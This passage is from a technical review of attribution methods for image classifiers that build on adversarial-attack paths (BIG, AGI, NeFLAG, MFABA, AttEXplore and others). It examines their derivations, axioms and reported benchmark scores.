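| Network | Distance, projected gradient descent only | Distance, all attacks | Images with an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.549 | 0.548 | 72.1% |
| ImageNet, robust (length limit 3) | 2.870 | 2.617 | 74.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.412 | 0.120 | 98.7% |

The extra attacks helped a lot on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on the ordinary ImageNet network. On that network, the search found no adversarial example for 28% of the images, so BIG started from the last image that projected gradient descent produced. The network still assigned this image to the original class, so these explanations did not start at a boundary.

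Wang and colleagues object that AGI's attack, without the other two, doesn't guarantee a close adversarial example. For the ordinary ImageNet network, their own figures suggest that omitting those two matters little. AGI's step size matters far more. If both methods use pixel values from 0 to 1, a single AGI step that changes every value by 0.05 has a length of 19.4, about 35 times the average distance in BIG's search.

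### Scores against hand-drawn boxes

To test the explanations, Wang and colleagues used 1,500 correctly classified photographs from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each came with a hand-drawn box around the object, covering less than 80% of the picture. They used four measures, all with higher values counting as better:

- Localisation is the number of pixels with positive attributions inside the box, divided by the number of pixels that are in the box, have positive attributions, or both.
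- The energy score is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box.
- The positive percentage is the share of attribution inside the box that is positive, after taking absolute values for the total.
- Concentration adds up the absolute attributions inside the box, scaled to sum to 1, after dividing each by its distance from their centre of mass.

| Network and measure | BIG | BSM | AGI | IG | Saliency map |
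|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, localisation | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary, energy | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary, positive percentage | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, concentration | 4.35 | 3.88 | 4.01 | 3.97 | 3.92 |
| Robust, localisation | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Robust, energy | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Robust, positive percentage | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
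| Robust, concentration | 5.03 | 4.12 | 4.32 | 4.37 | 4.10 |

BIG has the best score in every row, apart from a tie with AGI on localisation for the robust network. But localisation and positive percentage tend to be higher for maps with many positive values, wherever those values are. Suppose the box covers half the picture. A map that marks a random 50% of the pixels as positive has a localisation score of 0.33, while one that gives every pixel the same positive value scores 0.5, with a perfect positive percentage. BIG tends to produce positive credits, as the linear case shows, so its lead on these two measures could come from that tendency alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the high positive percentages may come from the choice of baseline.

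The energy score doesn't have this problem, because a random map's score is the share of the picture inside the box. On the ordinary network, BIG scored 0.04 higher than IG, but SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored slightly higher than BIG, at 0.55. On the robust network, BIG scored 0.09 higher than IG, which is better evidence that BIG puts more of its attribution on the object.

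In theory, the gradient at the boundary explains the decision better than the gradient at the image, so BSM should have beaten the saliency map, but their scores are almost identical. Wang and colleagues conclude that one boundary segment is not enough. Another possibility is that BIG benefits from multiplying the gradient by $x - x'$, which makes most credits positive and gives extra weight to steep slopes. Squaring every slope in the saliency map would have been a simple way to check this.

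Wang and colleagues also looked for a link between boundaries and localisation within the ordinary network. Images whose saliency map was closer to BSM tended to have better localisation and energy scores, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.46. The correlation was −0.19 for the positive percentage and 0.07 for concentration.

Wang and colleagues warn that some boxes miss relevant objects and others include too much background. Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted that an object's surroundings can matter too, giving the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where IG also highlighted part of the leaf. Wang and colleagues chose boxes to find out whether the network connects a label with the relevant features, so these scores do not test faithfulness. Their edited photograph of two dogs comes closer to doing so. In that photograph, BIG gave the most importance to the black dog, on which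 the prediction depended.

### Whether AGI's curve breaks symmetry

Wang and colleagues also object that AGI's curved path violates the symmetry axiom, while BIG's straight line satisfies it. The axiom applies to interchangeable pixels that have equal values at both ends of the path. Pan and colleagues claim that AGI satisfies three other axioms (sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness) and do not mention symmetry.

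Wang and colleagues' appendix uses the example $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1). The output rises only on the second part, so the second pixel gets all the credit. But AGI's signed step moves every pixel whose slope is not exactly 0, rather than one pixel at a time. Wang and colleagues also say that a straight line would give both pixels a credit of 1, but this violates completeness because the output rises by only 1. The straight line also runs along a kink, the problem that Lerma and Lucas raised.

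Two results that Kapishnikov and colleagues proved for Guided IG show when AGI preserves symmetry. If two pixels are interchangeable and have equal values, their slopes are equal. If they stay equal along the whole path, their credits are equal too. Suppose the outputs for the true class and the false class both treat two equal pixels interchangeably. The false class's slopes are then the same for both pixels, so the attack moves them by the same amount and they stay equal. The true class's slopes are also the same, so each step gives both pixels the same credit. With only two classes, if one class's output treats the pixels interchangeably, the other's does too, because each probability is 1 minus the other.

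Symmetry can fail if the false class treats the pixels differently. Let the true class's output be $x_1 x_2$, and suppose the attack follows the false class's slopes from (1, 1) through (0.9, 1.1) and (0.8, 1.0) to (0.9, 0.9). The pixels are equal at both ends, but exact integration gives them credits of 0.115 and 0.075. This breaks the axiom, though the pixels would separate and then meet again only by coincidence. If they end with different values, the axiom doesn't apply. AGI doesn't use a random starting point, which would also separate the pixels.

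BIG's straight line doesn't guarantee equal credit for interchangeable pixels either. For the same minimum function, with a boundary where it equals 1, the input (2, 2) has two closest boundary points, (1, 2) and (2, 1). BIG gives all the credit to the first pixel if it starts from (1, 2), and to the second if it starts from (2, 1). It still satisfies the axiom, but only because the pixels have different baseline values. AGI would lower both pixels together and give them equal credit, if the software splits the slope evenly when they are tied.

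Both methods have a more serious difficulty with a different axiom, affine scale invariance, which requires that changing a feature's units leaves its credit the same. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* shows that symmetry singles out the straight line only together with this axiom. AGI moves every pixel value by the same number of units, and BIG measures distance in those units. Rescaling the red, green and blue values by different amounts, as image software often does before classification, can therefore change AGI's path and BIG's starting point even if the classifier's predictions stay the same.

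## Averaging gradients around the input without a path

Two years after AGI, the same research group introduced NeFLAG, a method that doesn't use an attack path, in *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023). NeFLAG finds points around the photograph where the class score should be lower, takes one gradient at each, multiplies it by the displacement from that point to the photograph, and adds up the results.

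Li and colleagues mainly object that AGI's attack can follow a completely different path if it starts from a slightly different point. Every gradient on the path counts towards the attribution, so the map may change too. They add that neither IG nor AGI guarantees the best path. Ideally, they argue, a method would account for every possible baseline and path.

They report no measurements of this instability. AGI's search has no random start, so the criticism applies more naturally to two almost identical photographs, such as one image before and after compression. The attacks on the two could well follow different paths because gradients change so quickly, but how much the final AGI maps would differ is unknown. Adding up 20 maps may hide some of the difference.

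### Flux and divergence

The gradient of a class score, $F = \nabla f$, gives an arrow at every possible image, pointing in the direction in which the score rises fastest. We can treat these arrows as the flow of a fluid and draw a closed surface around the photograph. The flux at a point on the surface is $F \cdot \hat{n}$, where $\hat{n}$ is the unit vector pointing straight outwards. The flux is positive where the fluid leaves and negative where it enters, so the score falls as you move outwards from a point with negative flux.

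Divergence is the net outflow from a tiny region, per unit of volume:

$$\mathrm{div}\,F = \sum_j \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_j}.$$

Since $F$ already consists of slopes, these terms are second derivatives, which measure how fast each slope changes. The divergence theorem equates the total divergence inside a closed surface $S$ with the total flux through it:

$$\int_V \mathrm{div}\,F\,dV = \oint_S F\cdot\hat{n}\,dS .$$

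For example, the score $-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$ has a peak at the origin, and its gradient arrows $(-x_1, -x_2)$ all point there. On a circle of radius $r$ around the peak, the outward flux per unit length is $-r$, so the total flux is $-2\pi r^2$. The divergence is $-2$ everywhere, and multiplying it by the circle's area $\pi r^2$ gives the same total.

Li and colleagues start with the idea of summing the divergence over a neighbourhood of the photograph, separately for each pixel. This requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large network, so they use the divergence theorem to replace them with gradients on the neighbourhood's surface.

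### Keeping only the negative flux

In a linear model the arrows are the same everywhere, so as much fluid enters a sphere as leaves it and the total flux is 0. To get a useful explanation, Li and colleagues keep only $S^-$, the part of the sphere where the flux is negative:

$$w = \int_{S^-} F \odot \hat{n}\,dS ,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. They reason that the network has already chosen a class, so the directions that make this class less likely are more informative than those that make it more likely.

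After this step, the divergence theorem no longer justifies the formula, because the theorem holds only for the flux through the whole closed surface. In a linear model, for example, the divergence is 0 everywhere but the negative flux is not. Looking at gradients in directions where the score falls is still a sensible rule of thumb.

Keeping the whole surface would not have fixed the derivation either, because second derivatives measure curvature, not contribution. The logits of a ReLU network have constant slopes inside a linear region, so a small enough sphere would give every pixel a score of 0. Li and colleagues also say that $w$ recovers the weights of a local linear model, but for a linear model $w$ is proportional to the negative of the squared weights.

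### The algorithm line by line

The user chooses a radius $\varepsilon$, a number of samples $n$ and a maximum number of search steps $m$. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Set every pixel's attribution to 0.
2. Draw a random point $\tilde{x}$ on the sphere of radius $\varepsilon$ around the photograph $x$.
3. Compute the gradient at $\tilde{x}$ and move the point to $x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(F(\tilde{x}))$.
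4. Repeat line 3 up to $m$ times.
5. Compute the gradient at the final point and add $F(\tilde{x}) \odot (x - \tilde{x})$ to the attribution.
6. Return to line 2 until there are $n$ samples.

This order follows the derivation. The printed pseudocode puts the random draw inside the inner loop, which would discard each step's result before the next step. It also has no rule for stopping early, although the search took fewer than two of the 20 allowed steps on average. Nor does it check that the final point has negative flux.

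The search comes from a lemma about the same update without the sign, $x - \varepsilon F/\lVert F\rVert$. Li and colleagues state that repeating this update leads to a local minimum of the score on the sphere. Their proof uses an approximation that is accurate only when the gradient already points straight at the centre, so the proof assumes the search has nearly finished.

The lemma is false as stated. Take the score $x_1^2 + x_2^2/2$ on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. From (0.6, 0.8), the update leads to (−0.83, −0.55), then (0.95, 0.32), and eventually jumps back and forth between points near (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The score there is 1, the maximum on the circle. The minimum is 0.5, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). However, the circle in this example surrounds a low point of the score. Flipping the sign of the score turns the low point into a peak, which is closer to a confident prediction,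 and the update then does find the minimum.

### A corner instead of a sphere

Li and colleagues add the sign because the original update would favour the points with the most negative flux, and they want points spread more evenly. Taking the sign is deterministic, although they describe it as a source of extra randomness. Any two starting points whose slopes have the same signs end up in the same place.

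It also moves the point off the sphere. Every pixel value now moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, so $\tilde{x}$ lies at a corner of a cube around the photograph. For an image with 150,528 values and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the distance from the photograph is 38.8, twice the length of one AGI step, instead of 0.1. Yet Li and colleagues say the sphere is critical because a less symmetrical shape would distort the result even for a linear model. They also want a small radius, so that the flux is close to the change in score divided by the distance.

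For the earlier two-pixel score $x_1x_2 - 1$, with the input (2, 1) and a radius of 0.5, both slopes are positive everywhere on the circle. Every random draw therefore ends at the corner (1.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from the input. The slopes there are 0.5 and 1.5, which gives credits of 0.25 and 0.75.

The random draw in line 2 has the opposite problem. A point 0.1 away in 150,528 dimensions differs from the photograph by only about 0.00026 per pixel value, a small fraction of one grey level. If the code samples the sphere as described, all the searches start from practically the same image, and extra samples help only if such tiny differences lead to different corners. Li and colleagues criticize AGI for this same sensitivity, though averaging over many samples makes it less of a problem.

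### One step of a Taylor expansion

The update is better understood as a single-step adversarial attack on the true class's score. A first-order Taylor expansion from the resulting point gives

$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_j \frac{\partial f(\tilde{x})}{\partial x_j}\,(x_j - \tilde{x}_j) + \eta ,$$

where $\eta$ is the error from ignoring curvature. The terms of the sum are exactly the credits that NeFLAG adds for one sample. If $\eta$ is small, they add up to the difference in score between the photograph and $\tilde{x}$. In the two-pixel example they add up to 1, while the true difference is 1.25.

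IG from the same point would average the gradient along the whole line to the photograph, whereas NeFLAG uses only the gradient at that point. Pan therefore describes NeFLAG with one sample as IG with a random baseline and a single gradient. The claim that NeFLAG needs no baseline is true only in that nobody picks one by hand. The credits still depend on the difference between the photograph and another image, and the user still has to choose the distance between them.

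Completeness no longer holds, because $\eta$ is no longer guaranteed to vanish. At a distance of 38.8, $\eta$ could be large, and Li and colleagues don't report how close the attribution totals came to satisfying completeness.

### Scores on 5,000 images

Li and colleagues tested NeFLAG with a radius of 0.1 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each class, and three networks.

| Method | Insertion, VGG19 | Insertion, ResNet152 | Insertion, InceptionV3 | Deletion, VGG19 | Deletion, ResNet152 | Deletion, InceptionV3 |
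|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.223 | 0.332 | 0.375 | 0.071 | 0.132 | 0.122 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.312 | 0.380 | 0.465 | 0.065 | 0.091 | 0.079 |
| Guided IG | 0.304 | 0.437 | 0.465 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.096 |
| Expected gradients | 0.338 | 0.447 | 0.478 | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.049 |
| AGI | 0.401 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.040 | 0.068 | 0.059 |
| NeFLAG, 1 sample | 0.416 | 0.485 | 0.544 | 0.034 | 0.055 | 0.048 |
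| NeFLAG, 10 samples | 0.521 | 0.568 | 0.618 | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.066 |
| NeFLAG, 20 samples | 0.535 | 0.578 | 0.625 | 0.059 | 0.081 | 0.068 |

Each number is the average of two rounds, one that filled the missing pixels with black and one that filled them from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. The blurred copy still contains broad shapes and colours that the network may recognise, so the two rounds measure somewhat different things, and the averages don't show whether NeFLAG led in both. They also aren't comparable with AGI's original scores, which used a blank image for insertion.

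With one sample, NeFLAG beat every other method on both scores for all three networks. Its insertion lead over AGI was 0.064 on InceptionV3 but only 0.015 on VGG19 and 0.005 on ResNet152, again reported without a measure of spread. With 20 samples, the lead was at least 0.098 on every network, but its deletion score was worse than AGI's. Insertion minus deletion on InceptionV3 was 0.421 for AGI, 0.496 for NeFLAG with one sample and 0.557 with 20.

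The deletion result for one sample depends on the radius. When Li and colleagues changed the radius to 0.05, the deletion score on InceptionV3 rose from 0.048 to 0.071, and at 0.2 it rose to 0.065. Both scores are worse than AGI's 0.059. Changing the radius also made the deletion score worse than AGI's on the other two networks. Insertion minus deletion stayed above AGI's at all three radii, so the lead on this combined score is less sensitive to the radius than the lead on deletion.

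In an earlier test on 1,000 photographs in Pan's dissertation, NeFLAG's advantage over AGI was also smaller with one sample than with 20. On InceptionV3, AGI's insertion score was 0.483, and NeFLAG's was 0.494 with one sample and 0.571 with 20. Expected gradients scored 0.210 in this test and 0.478 in the later one. Such a large difference for the same method suggests that the scores depend heavily on the images, settings and replacement pixels.

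NeFLAG also takes little compute. The search took an average of 1.93 steps per sample on InceptionV3, or about 39 for 20 samples, while AGI with 20 false classes can need 800 gradients. However, the appendix counts AGI as a single path of 20 steps, and according to the main text the experiments used 20 false classes. If the scores came from one class, the comparison would be unfair to AGI, whose original insertion scores rose with the number of classes.

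How researchers process AGI's maps may also affect its scores. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (2023) removed AGI's thresholding before scoring it, because thresholding breaks the axioms of path methods. AGI then did poorly in the comparison with IG. Li and colleagues mention clipping the maps for display but don't say whether they also clipped them before scoring.

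Their pictures add little evidence beyond the scores. They count a map as faithful if it focuses on the object and has a clear shape, and they praise NeFLAG for tracing the slender outline of a rock python. As with AGI's elephant, the outline doesn't show that the network relied on the whole animal.

### What this means for AGI's path

Pan and colleagues justified AGI's curved attack path as the shortest route through the network's features. NeFLAG doesn't follow such a path, yet it scored higher. A method can therefore get a high insertion score without one, and AGI's scores are poor evidence for the theory behind its path.

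The result doesn't prove that the curve is harmful, because the two methods differ in other ways. NeFLAG moves away from the true class without targeting a particular false one, covers the whole distance in one step, and doesn't use the gradients in between. A cleaner test would keep AGI's adversarial examples and replace each path with a single gradient at its far end.

Dropping the path isn't enough by itself to beat AGI. SmoothGrad, like NeFLAG, has no path, and it did worse than AGI on both scores for all three networks. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* credits SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies with reducing the shattered-gradient effect. NeFLAG searches for points where the network's score should be lower and multiplies each gradient by the displacement. Either difference could account for NeFLAG's advantage over SmoothGrad.

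## Faster and more transferable attacks as the source of the path

NeFLAG abandoned AGI's path, but several other successors kept a path and changed how they find it. MFABA uses a faster attack, and AttEXplore uses attacks that also fool other networks. IG² follows a path toward an image whose internal features resemble those of a real example from another class. Local Attribution stays close to the original photograph, on the grounds that attack paths go too far from it. In their papers, all four methods scored better than most of their competitors, but several of those leads depend on how the researchers calculated the score.

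### One untargeted attack instead of twenty

MFABA ("more faithful and accelerated boundary-based attribution") follows an untargeted attack, which makes the true class less likely until the model predicts any other class. It therefore needs only one search, while AGI runs 20. *MFABA* argues that this path is also more relevant, because an attack aimed at one particular class can move toward a distant boundary when another is much closer.

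Each step raises the training loss, $L = -\log P_t$. The "smooth" version takes signed steps, as AGI does, and the "sharp" version moves each pixel in proportion to the gradient of the loss with respect to that pixel. The search stops when the predicted class changes, typically after three to ten steps, or after 50 steps if it doesn't.

The sharp version may often reach that limit. With the paper's step size of 0.01, 50 sharp steps cover a distance of at most 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is slightly less than the average distance of 0.55 at which Wang and colleagues found adversarial examples for an ordinary ImageNet network.

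### Slopes at both ends of a step

MFABA reduces the error that AGI makes by using only the slopes at the start of each step. The correction comes from a second-order Taylor expansion. Let $d^s$ be the step from $x^s$ to $x^{s+1}$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives at $x^s$. Then

$$L(x^{s+1}) \approx L(x^s) + \nabla L(x^s)^\top d^s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d^s)^\top H\, d^s .$$

For an image with 150,528 values, $H$ would have more than 22 billion entries. But the formula needs only the product $Hd^s$, which is approximately the change in the gradient over the step, $\nabla L(x^{s+1}) - \nabla L(x^s)$. Substituting this gives

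$$L(x^{s+1}) - L(x^s) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla L(x^s) + \nabla L(x^{s+1})\big)^\top d^s .$$

This is the trapezoid rule from numerical integration. Each pixel's credit is its step times the average of its slopes at the start and end of that step. The attack already computes nearly all these gradients, so the correction needs only one extra gradient, at the final image.

For the earlier score $x_1x_2 - 1$ and the two-step path from (2, 1) to (1.5, 0.5), the calculation is:

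| Step | Slopes at start | Slopes at end | Average | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) to (1.75, 0.75) | (1, 2) | (0.75, 1.75) | (0.875, 1.875) | (0.21875, 0.46875) |
| (1.75, 0.75) to (1.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 1.75) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.625, 1.625) | (0.15625, 0.40625) |

The totals, 0.375 and 0.875, add up to 1.25, the exact change in the score, whereas AGI's sum was 1.375. The trapezoid rule is exact here because the score is quadratic, so its Taylor expansion has no terms above second order.

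Averaging the slopes at both ends of a step also helps when the probability is nearly flat at the start. In the earlier example, one step lowered the true class's probability from 0.99 to 0.4, and AGI's rule accounted for 0.05 of the 0.59 change. Averaging gives 0.62, but large steps can still cause large errors. If the step went from 0.99 to 0.01, the curve would be nearly flat at both ends, and averaging would give 0.09 instead of 0.98.

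*MFABA* reports an "error rate" for the totals, with and without the correction. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, the correction lowered the rate from 0.261 to 0.012, and on CIFAR-100 from 0.102 to 0.042. The printed formula is

$$\left|\frac{\text{sum of attributions}}{L(x^n) - L(x^0)}\right| ,$$

where $x^n$ is the last image on the path. A perfect method would score 1 on this formula, not 0, so the researchers probably calculated the relative difference between the two quantities instead. The table also gives exactly 0.01165 for MFABA both on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 and on ImageNet with EfficientNet. Two unrelated tests are unlikely to agree to five decimal places, so one of these values may be a copying error.

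### Which output to explain

MFABA explains softmax probabilities. *MFABA* defends this choice with an invented example in which an attack changes the logits of three classes:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Logit after | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Probability before | 0.306 | 0.338 | 0.356 |
| Probability after | 0.306 | 0.356 | 0.338 |

The prediction changes from class C to class B, even though C's logit rises. A path method that explains C's logit from this adversarial example would give the pixels attributions that sum to −0.05, as if the original image contained evidence against its own class. Explaining C's probability instead gives a positive sum of about 0.017.

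The example is a good argument against using one logit by itself, as BIG does, but it doesn't show that probabilities are the only solution. The difference between the logits of C and B falls from 0.05 to −0.05, so it also captures the change of class, and it avoids the flat slopes of a confident probability. The paper's evidence for probabilities on real networks consists of heatmaps, and the paper doesn't test the difference between logits.

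### MFABA's speed and scores

*MFABA* measures speed as the largest number of images that one machine could explain per second:

| Images and network | AGI | BIG | IG | MFABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 6.76 | 51.6 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 0.21 | 0.32 | 10.4 | 40.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 1.35 | 24.6 | 137 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 1.36 | 24.3 | 163 |

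MFABA's speed advantage over AGI on ImageNet is plausible given the number of gradients alone. AGI can need 800 gradients for one explanation, while MFABA usually needs about ten or fewer. MFABA also uses less memory, so it can process more images at once.

The exact ratios are less reliable. CIFAR images have only 3,072 values each, and the other three methods all ran faster on them than on ImageNet, but AGI ran slower. Its speed must therefore depend on something besides the time each gradient takes to compute, such as how often its searches reached the step limit or how efficiently its code ran.

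On faithfulness tests, the results were mixed:

| Method | Insertion, Inception-v3 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, VGG16 | Deletion, Inception-v3 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.279 | 0.144 | 0.102 | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| IG | 0.322 | 0.147 | 0.097 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| BIG | 0.484 | 0.291 | 0.227 | 0.056 | 0.049 | 0.039 |
| AGI | 0.463 | 0.370 | 0.291 | 0.059 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
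| MFABA, sharp | 0.541 | 0.324 | 0.286 | 0.063 | 0.057 | 0.041 |

MFABA had the best insertion score on Inception-v3, but AGI scored higher on the other two networks. MFABA's deletion scores were the worst on all three. *MFABA* calls this an acceptable trade-off for the speed, which is reasonable for someone who has to explain thousands of images, but the deletion scores are harder to reconcile with "more faithful" in the method's name.

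The paper also criticizes BIG's straight line because some images on it can have a lower loss than the photograph. It calls these images "non-aggressive" and shows that removing them from the calculation makes a heatmap look cleaner. But a path integral without some of its steps no longer satisfies completeness.

### Why an attack that fools other networks might help

An adversarial example is transferable if it also fools networks other than the one used to create it. Attackers want transferable examples because they often can't compute the gradients of the network they target. *AttEXplore* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that transferability should also improve explanations.

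Most training images lie far from the decision boundary, so the boundary's exact position depends partly on chance and can differ between two equally accurate networks. An ordinary attack may end in a small region that only one of them misclassifies, and the path to that region reflects a quirk of that network. An attack that has to work on several networks is more likely to change features that all of them use to recognise the object.

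AttEXplore instead alters the image to imitate the effect of using several networks. Zhu and colleagues justify this with a linear model $y = w^\top x$ with weights (1, 2) and input (3, 4), whose output is 11. Setting either the first input value or the first weight to 0 lowers the output to 8, so changing the input can have the same effect as changing the model. The analogy is weaker for a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in the image, so blacking out one pixel is not equivalent to changing any of those weights.

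A bigger difficulty is that an attribution should explain one particular network. If that network relies on a quirk, a faithful map has to show it, and an attack that avoids the quirk may give a worse explanation. In AttEXplore's defense, quirks near the boundary may not have influenced the prediction for the original photograph. Whether they did depends on the network and the image, so the case for transferability needs evidence.

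### AttEXplore step by step

At each step, AttEXplore makes $N$ altered copies of the current image (20 in the main experiments). For each copy, it adds random noise to the pixels, then rewrites the image as a sum of cosine waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad shapes, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. It then multiplies the strength of each wave by a random factor and converts the result back to pixels.

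It then averages the loss gradient over the copies and takes a signed step. With $\tilde{x}_i$ for the copies and $\eta$ for the step size,

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla L(\tilde{x}_i), \qquad d = \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar{g}), \qquad \text{credit of pixel } j = d_j\,\bar{g}_j = \eta\,|\bar{g}_j| .$$

In the last equality, every credit is an absolute value because the path takes its direction from the same averaged gradient that it adds up. AttEXplore's map is therefore a sum of absolute, smoothed gradients at several images near the photograph, which makes it more like SmoothGrad than IG. The credits need not satisfy completeness either, because the gradients come from altered copies rather than from points on the path.

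Zhu and colleagues compared it with AGI and other methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Insertion, Inception-v3 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, VGG16 | Deletion, Inception-v3 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.397 | 0.256 | 0.209 | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.450 | 0.254 | 0.317 | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.084 |
| AGI | 0.424 | 0.380 | 0.259 | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.032 |
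| AttEXplore | 0.473 | 0.420 | 0.319 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.023 |

AttEXplore beat AGI on both insertion and deletion scores for all three networks, so its advantage doesn't depend on ignoring deletion. Adding steps to the path or copies to each step had little effect. On Inception-v3, going from 5 to 30 steps raised the insertion score from 0.462 to 0.466, and going from 10 to 60 copies per step raised it from 0.460 to 0.468.

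In a speed test, AttEXplore explained 47.3 images per second, compared with 19.7 for IG and 0.88 for AGI. The advantage over IG is surprising because AttEXplore's ten steps with 20 copies each require 200 gradients, which is within IG's usual range. The ratio therefore depends heavily on how many steps IG took.

### AttEXplore++ and the best attack for each network

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, replaced AttEXplore's attack with nine others. These are some of the insertion scores:

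| Attack | What it adds to a basic iterated attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | nothing | 0.406 | 0.271 | 0.457 |
| MIM | momentum from earlier steps | 0.419 | 0.286 | 0.407 |
| DIM | random rescaling of the image | 0.432 | 0.327 | 0.396 |
| SIA | random changes that keep the image's structure | 0.395 | 0.287 | 0.455 |
| TIM | shifted copies of the image | 0.437 | 0.351 | 0.412 |
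| MIG | integrated gradients at every step, with momentum | 0.534 | 0.435 | 0.525 |
| GRA | gradients from many nearby images | 0.497 | 0.438 | 0.636 |

On Inception-v3, the best attack raised the insertion score from 0.406 to 0.534. Zhu and colleagues conclude that transferability plays a key role in this improvement. But they didn't measure how often each attack's images fooled other networks, so they can't show that scores rose with transferability.

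Some results in the paper's table count against this explanation. SIA is a recent attack designed to transfer well, yet it scored below the basic attack on Inception-v3. MIM, DIM, SIA and TIM all scored below the basic attack on MaxViT-T, a network that combines convolutions with the attention mechanism used in language models.

The two best attacks also both average many gradients, which reduces noise whether or not the attack transfers. MIG computes IG at every step, and GRA combines gradients from many images around the current one. SmoothGrad averages gradients without attacking anything, and on MaxViT-T it beat the final method on both insertion (0.643 to 0.637) and deletion (0.112 to 0.175). The lead on insertion is tiny, but if transferability mattered most, a method without a path or an adversarial example should not match the best attack. On Inception-v3, however, SmoothGrad scored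 only 0.293, so averaging can't be the whole explanation either.

AttEXplore++ uses whichever attack worked best on each network. This gives it an advantage, because the attack is chosen on the same scores that the paper then reports, while every competing method had only one attempt per network. The text also mistakenly names GRA as the attack chosen for VGG16. The reported score of 0.349 matches MIG's, while GRA scored 0.326.

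The saliency map's results are another reason for caution. It scored 0.397 on Inception-v3 in the AttEXplore paper and 0.198 in the AttEXplore++ paper, while IG scored 0.227 in both. One comparison may have ranked pixels by the absolute slope and the other by the signed slope. The saliency map nearly equals AttEXplore with the basic attack if the first figure is used, but scores half as much as it if the second is used.

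### Separating broad shapes from fine detail

A later successor from a different research group, *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025), splits each image's frequencies into a low band, which holds 90% of the image's energy, and a high band. Its method, FAMPE, randomises the two bands separately and uses a setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 to control their balance.

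The paper describes $\alpha$ as the amount of noise in the low band, but in the printed formula $\alpha$ multiplies the whole band. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula removes the broad shapes altogether, so the gradients come from images that contain little besides edges.

Yavari and colleagues report an average gain of 13% over AttEXplore in insertion score. To get it, they made 11 maps of each photograph, each with a different value of $\alpha$, and kept the highest insertion score. The fourth column below shows the best result for any single value of $\alpha$.

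| Network | AGI | AttEXplore | FAMPE, one setting for all images | FAMPE, best setting per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.414 | 0.424 | 0.422 | 0.480 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.357 | 0.349 | 0.325 | 0.390 |
| VGG16 | 0.294 | 0.288 | 0.280 | 0.329 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.479 | 0.465 | 0.521 | 0.574 |

With one setting for all images, FAMPE did worse than AttEXplore on the three convolutional networks and better on MaxViT-T. Picking the best of 11 attempts would raise the average score of almost any method with a random or adjustable component. The researchers also chose the lowest deletion score separately, so an image's two scores could come from different maps.

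The comparison in the second and third columns may be more useful than the new method. AttEXplore originally did better than AGI on both scores, but outside researchers using different software did not reproduce that advantage. In their test, AGI beat AttEXplore on three of the four networks, although the differences were small. AGI also had better deletion scores on all three convolutional networks, for example 0.065 against 0.100 on Inception-v3.

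### The objection to leaving the photograph's surroundings

All these attacks move the image further from the photograph with each step. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) object in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* that the later images lie outside the data the network learned to handle, so their gradients are not very informative. They also point out that once an attack has destroyed the features that identify a cat, it makes little sense to ask how important the remaining pixels are for "cat".

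The objection depends on what counts as outside the data, though it sounds convincing for noise-like images. Zhu and colleagues count an image as outside if the network no longer assigns it the original class. When we explain the prediction for a koala image, this definition puts a good photograph of a polecat outside the data and a strange image that the network still calls a koala inside it.

The definition also affects AGI and MFABA differently. AGI's path can pass through several other classes on the way to its target, so many of its images may fail the test. MFABA stops as soon as the class changes, so only its last image fails.

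Their method, Local Attribution, limits pixel $j$ to a small range around its original value $x_j$:

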